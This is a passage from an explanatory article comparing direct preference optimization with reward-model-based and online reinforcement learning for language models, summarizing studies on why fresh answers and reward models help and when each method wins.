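They then saved every pair of answers from an online run, together with its label, and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. In random order, the policy trains on the same answers and labels, but most of the answers no longer match what it would write at that point. On three of the four datasets, this policy did little better than one trained on the ordinary fixed dataset, and on the fourth it nearly matched online training. A small amount of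 shuffling did no harm. So the policy usually has to train on the right answers at roughly the stage when it would write them, not just at some point in training.

Tang and colleagues also filled the fixed dataset with answers from highly trained policies, but offline training still improved only slightly on the starting model. Presumably the policy learned to distinguish between good answers that it was unlikely to write. Data resembling the starting policy's own answers worked better.

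Swamy and colleagues ran a similar test with DPO. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o judge the results. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The reward model had learned from the same comparisons as the offline policy, and online and offline training took the same number of steps. Online DPO still did clearly better. Even after offline DPO had finished, one round of online DPO improved the policy further without any new human judgements.

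One of their variations nearly isolates the effect of the reward model. All the answers came from the starting policy. Offline DPO trained on answers labelled by GPT-4o, while online DPO trained on other answers labelled by a reward model. The two did about equally well, so replacing GPT-4o's labels with the reward model's brought no benefit by itself. A further round of online DPO, on answers from the policy that DPO had already improved, did help. A reward model therefore seems useful mainly because it can judge answers that did not exist when people made their comparisons.

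### Is judging simpler than generating?

Fresh answers can help even when the labels contain no new information. Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that a good reward model is often simpler than a good policy. In a maze, a few comparisons may be enough to train a reward model to recognize that a path should reach the exit without going through a wall. A policy has to give a direction for every square, and comparisons of a few paths will leave many squares undecided.

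If so, the first stage finds a simple reward function that agrees with the comparisons, and the second stage considers only policies that are optimal for such a function. DPO searches all policies, including many that agree with the comparisons but are not optimal for any simple reward. Fitting a policy also means fitting its Q-function, because each token's probability depends on what could follow it. Reinforcement learning computes those consequences, whereas DPO has to infer them from the comparisons.

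This argument also assumes that training tends to find simple functions even in large networks. It needs this assumption because reward models and policies usually have about the same number of parameters, so by a simple count there are as many possible reward models as possible policies. Swamy and colleagues cite evidence for the assumption. In their experiments, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

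Two findings count against other explanations for the gap. Using nearly three times as many prompts made almost no difference, though it should have helped if additional samples merely made optimization easier. Earlier studies had also found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO closed only part of the gap, though it should have closed all of it if DPO's only problem were a weak penalty for leaving the reference policy.

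Their theory also predicts that the advantage should disappear when generating is as easy as judging. They tested this in two ways:

- The policy wrote summaries of only two words, which leaves little to plan. An online round then improved the win rate by at most about 1%.
- The reward counted how many words of the summary appeared, in order, in a reference summary written by a person. A judge needs to know the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement.

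Both results fit the prediction, but neither rules out other explanations. A fixed dataset can cover a far larger share of the possible two-word summaries than of the full-length ones, so coverage could also explain the first result. In the second test, no reward model could learn reference summaries it had never seen, and training on a poor reward model would not help, whatever causes the usual gap. The theory is plausible for summaries, but these tests do not establish it for other tasks.

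### How well a policy works as a judge

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues dispute the idea that DPO's implicit reward judges answers poorly because the same network must also learn to write good ones. One might expect this if judging is simpler than generating, but an answer can have a high implicit reward because it has become much more probable, even if it remains very rare.

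Suppose a model writes a correct answer once in a million attempts. Training that makes each correct answer e², or about 7.4, times as probable would give correct answers an implicit reward at least 2β higher than incorrect ones. The implicit reward would then rank every correct answer above every incorrect one, but the model would still write only about seven correct answers per million attempts.

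Razin and colleagues confirmed this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. The policy's implicit reward identified correct routes in new networks 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model, but the policy itself never generated a correct route.

Implicit rewards are nevertheless less accurate than ordinary reward models on many tasks, which Razin and colleagues attribute to how they are computed. An ordinary reward model turns the whole answer into a vector and computes the score from that. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so training on a comparison that raises one answer's score usually raises the scores of the others. The implicit reward instead adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens. When two wordings of the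 same idea could fill the same place in a sentence, making one more probable can make the other less probable and so lower its score.

In a simple test, researchers trained ordinary reward models and the implicit rewards from direct optimization to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the reward models still ranked them all correctly, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time.

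They then trained both kinds on realistic data, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each ranked a pair of answers correctly. The reworded tests for chat are paraphrases and translations, and those for mathematics come from another set of problems.

| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
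| General chat | Reworded chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Reworded mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row goes against the usual claim that implicit rewards generalize worse than explicit reward models. After training on chat, implicit rewards were ten percentage points more accurate on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain this, and they leave open whether implicit rewards are consistently more accurate on some tasks.

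These results are about how accurately a model judges answers, which can differ from how well a policy writes them. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, offline policies classified pairs from the dataset with 60% to 70% accuracy and online policies did no better than chance, yet the online policies wrote better answers. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating answers may explain why policies trained with DPO are worse, though it does not explain why their implicit rewards are worse.

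### When each method has the advantage

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), Shi, Song and colleagues assumed unlimited comparisons and exact optimization, so that only the limits of the models mattered. They measured success by the true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

| What the models can represent | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The true reward and the best policy | The methods tie |
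| The true reward, but not the best policy | The two-stage method is at least as good and sometimes better, even than online DPO |
| The best policy, but not the true reward | DPO is at least as good and sometimes better |
| Neither, but both models can express the same reward functions | The two-stage method and DPO tie, and online DPO can beat both |
| Neither, and one model is more flexible than the other | Either method can win |

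A small example shows why a limited policy hurts DPO. Suppose the delivery robot comes to two junctions equally often. Turning left is better by 10 units of utility at the first, and turning right is better by 2 at the second. The reward model can distinguish the junctions, but the robot's controller cannot, so it must turn left with the same probability at both. Turning left is better by 4 units on average, so with β at 1 and a uniform reference policy, the two-stage method turns left 98% of the time.

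DPO learns from the share of judgements that favour each option. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer left almost 100% of the time at the first junction and 12% of the time at the second. The single probability that best fits both is their average, so the DPO policy turns left 56% of the time. A large utility difference and a moderate one both produce nearly unanimous judgements, and DPO does not separately record which mistake loses more utility.

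If the controller can tell the junctions apart but the reward model cannot, the advantage reverses. The reward model fits the same average, and the policy trained on it turns left 56% of the time at both junctions. DPO learns to turn left almost always at the first junction and right 88% of the time at the second.

Shi and colleagues tested these cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), treating an existing reward model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the learned reward model by training only its last layers. As predicted, reinforcement learning beat online DPO when only the policy was limited, and did worse than online DPO when only the reward model was limited. The models were small and the limits artificial, but the results show that neither method is always better. Shi and colleagues also suggest that DPO beat PPO in the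 original 2023 paper partly because the reward model there was relatively weak.

They expect reward models to do better more often when data is limited. Suppose answers have d features, only k of which affect people's preferences. In a simple task where the model writes two tokens, they proved that the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's shrinks only in proportion to d / n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k log d is about 69, so apart from constants the reward model needs about a fourteenth as many comparisons. DPO needs more because it must also learn the value of everything the model might write next, which can depend on all d features even though the reward depends on only k.

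This proof assumes an estimator that finds the best small set of features, which can take an impractical amount of computation. For a practical estimator, the guaranteed error falls only with the square root of n, which is too weak to establish an advantage on datasets large enough for the proof about DPO to apply. Experiments support the advantage more directly. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from an existing safety dataset, and the reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. In Swamy and colleagues' summarization experiments, online DPO stayed 10 to 12 percentage points ahead of offline DPO as they varied the amount of data. They expect the lead to vanish with unlimited comparisons, but their dataset was too small to show this.

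### Results that favour direct methods

He et al. compared DPO with GRPO on the HH-RLHF dialogues in November 2026. While both policies were close to the reference policy, DPO had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence. As training continued, DPO's win rate peaked and then fell, although its accuracy at ranking new pairs kept rising. GRPO's win rate and learned reward rose together throughout the run.

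So direct training on people's judgements may be the better choice for a small adjustment, while fresh answers matter more for a large one. But Tang and colleagues found that online training generally did better than offline training at any given KL divergence. The studies do not directly contradict each other, because Tang and colleagues compared two methods with the same loss, whereas DPO and GRPO differ in both algorithm and data.

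Ultra-DPO is designed to combine the advantages of both approaches. It keeps the DPO loss on people's comparisons and adds a term for fresh answers. This term rewards answers in proportion to their implicit reward, with weight β₁, and penalizes distance from the reference policy, with weight β₂. He and colleagues report that Ultra-DPO beat DPO, PPO, GRPO and online preference methods on several benchmarks. The extra term has the same gradient as a multiple of (β₁ − β₂) KL(π, π_ref), so if β₁ is larger than β₂, it pushes the policy further in the direction the comparisons have already moved it. Any gain therefore comes from making fuller use of what was learned through DPO, since the term adds no second source of judgments to correct mistakes in it.

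*DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes another method based on a reward model, cautions that its own benchmark against DPO does not give both methods the same information. For a fairer comparison, it recommends testing methods that use a reward model against PPO with the same reward model, prompts and number of generated answers.

### What developers use

Swamy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model and then used it to score newly generated answers. Meta's developers still took this approach in 2026, using a reward model to guide the training of the social chat characters described earlier.

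Many developers use reward models and direct optimization together. According to Razin and colleagues, reward models filter training data, pick the best of several answers for further training, supply rewards for reinforcement learning, and help choose among answers when the finished model is in use. They also label pairs of answers for direct methods, as in NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B (2024). A model trained with DPO may therefore have learned largely from a reward model's labels.

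Models trained to reason step by step usually learn by reinforcement learning on answers they generate during training. *ABC-Align* (2026) describes GRPO as a standard way to train them. But GRPO specifies how to use a reward, not where the reward comes from. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the final answer against a known solution or run the code on tests, so nobody has to compare answers or fit a utility function. The success of reasoning models is therefore evidence for training on newly generated answers, but not for learned reward models.

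For most other requests, such as advice or a summary, no program can check the answer, so developers still depend on comparisons. DPO remains attractive for these requests because it doesn't require training a reward model or generating answers during training. For a team with limited computing power, the 0.7-point difference between the methods in Ivison and colleagues' tests may not justify the extra computation, especially since a better set of comparisons could bring a larger gain.
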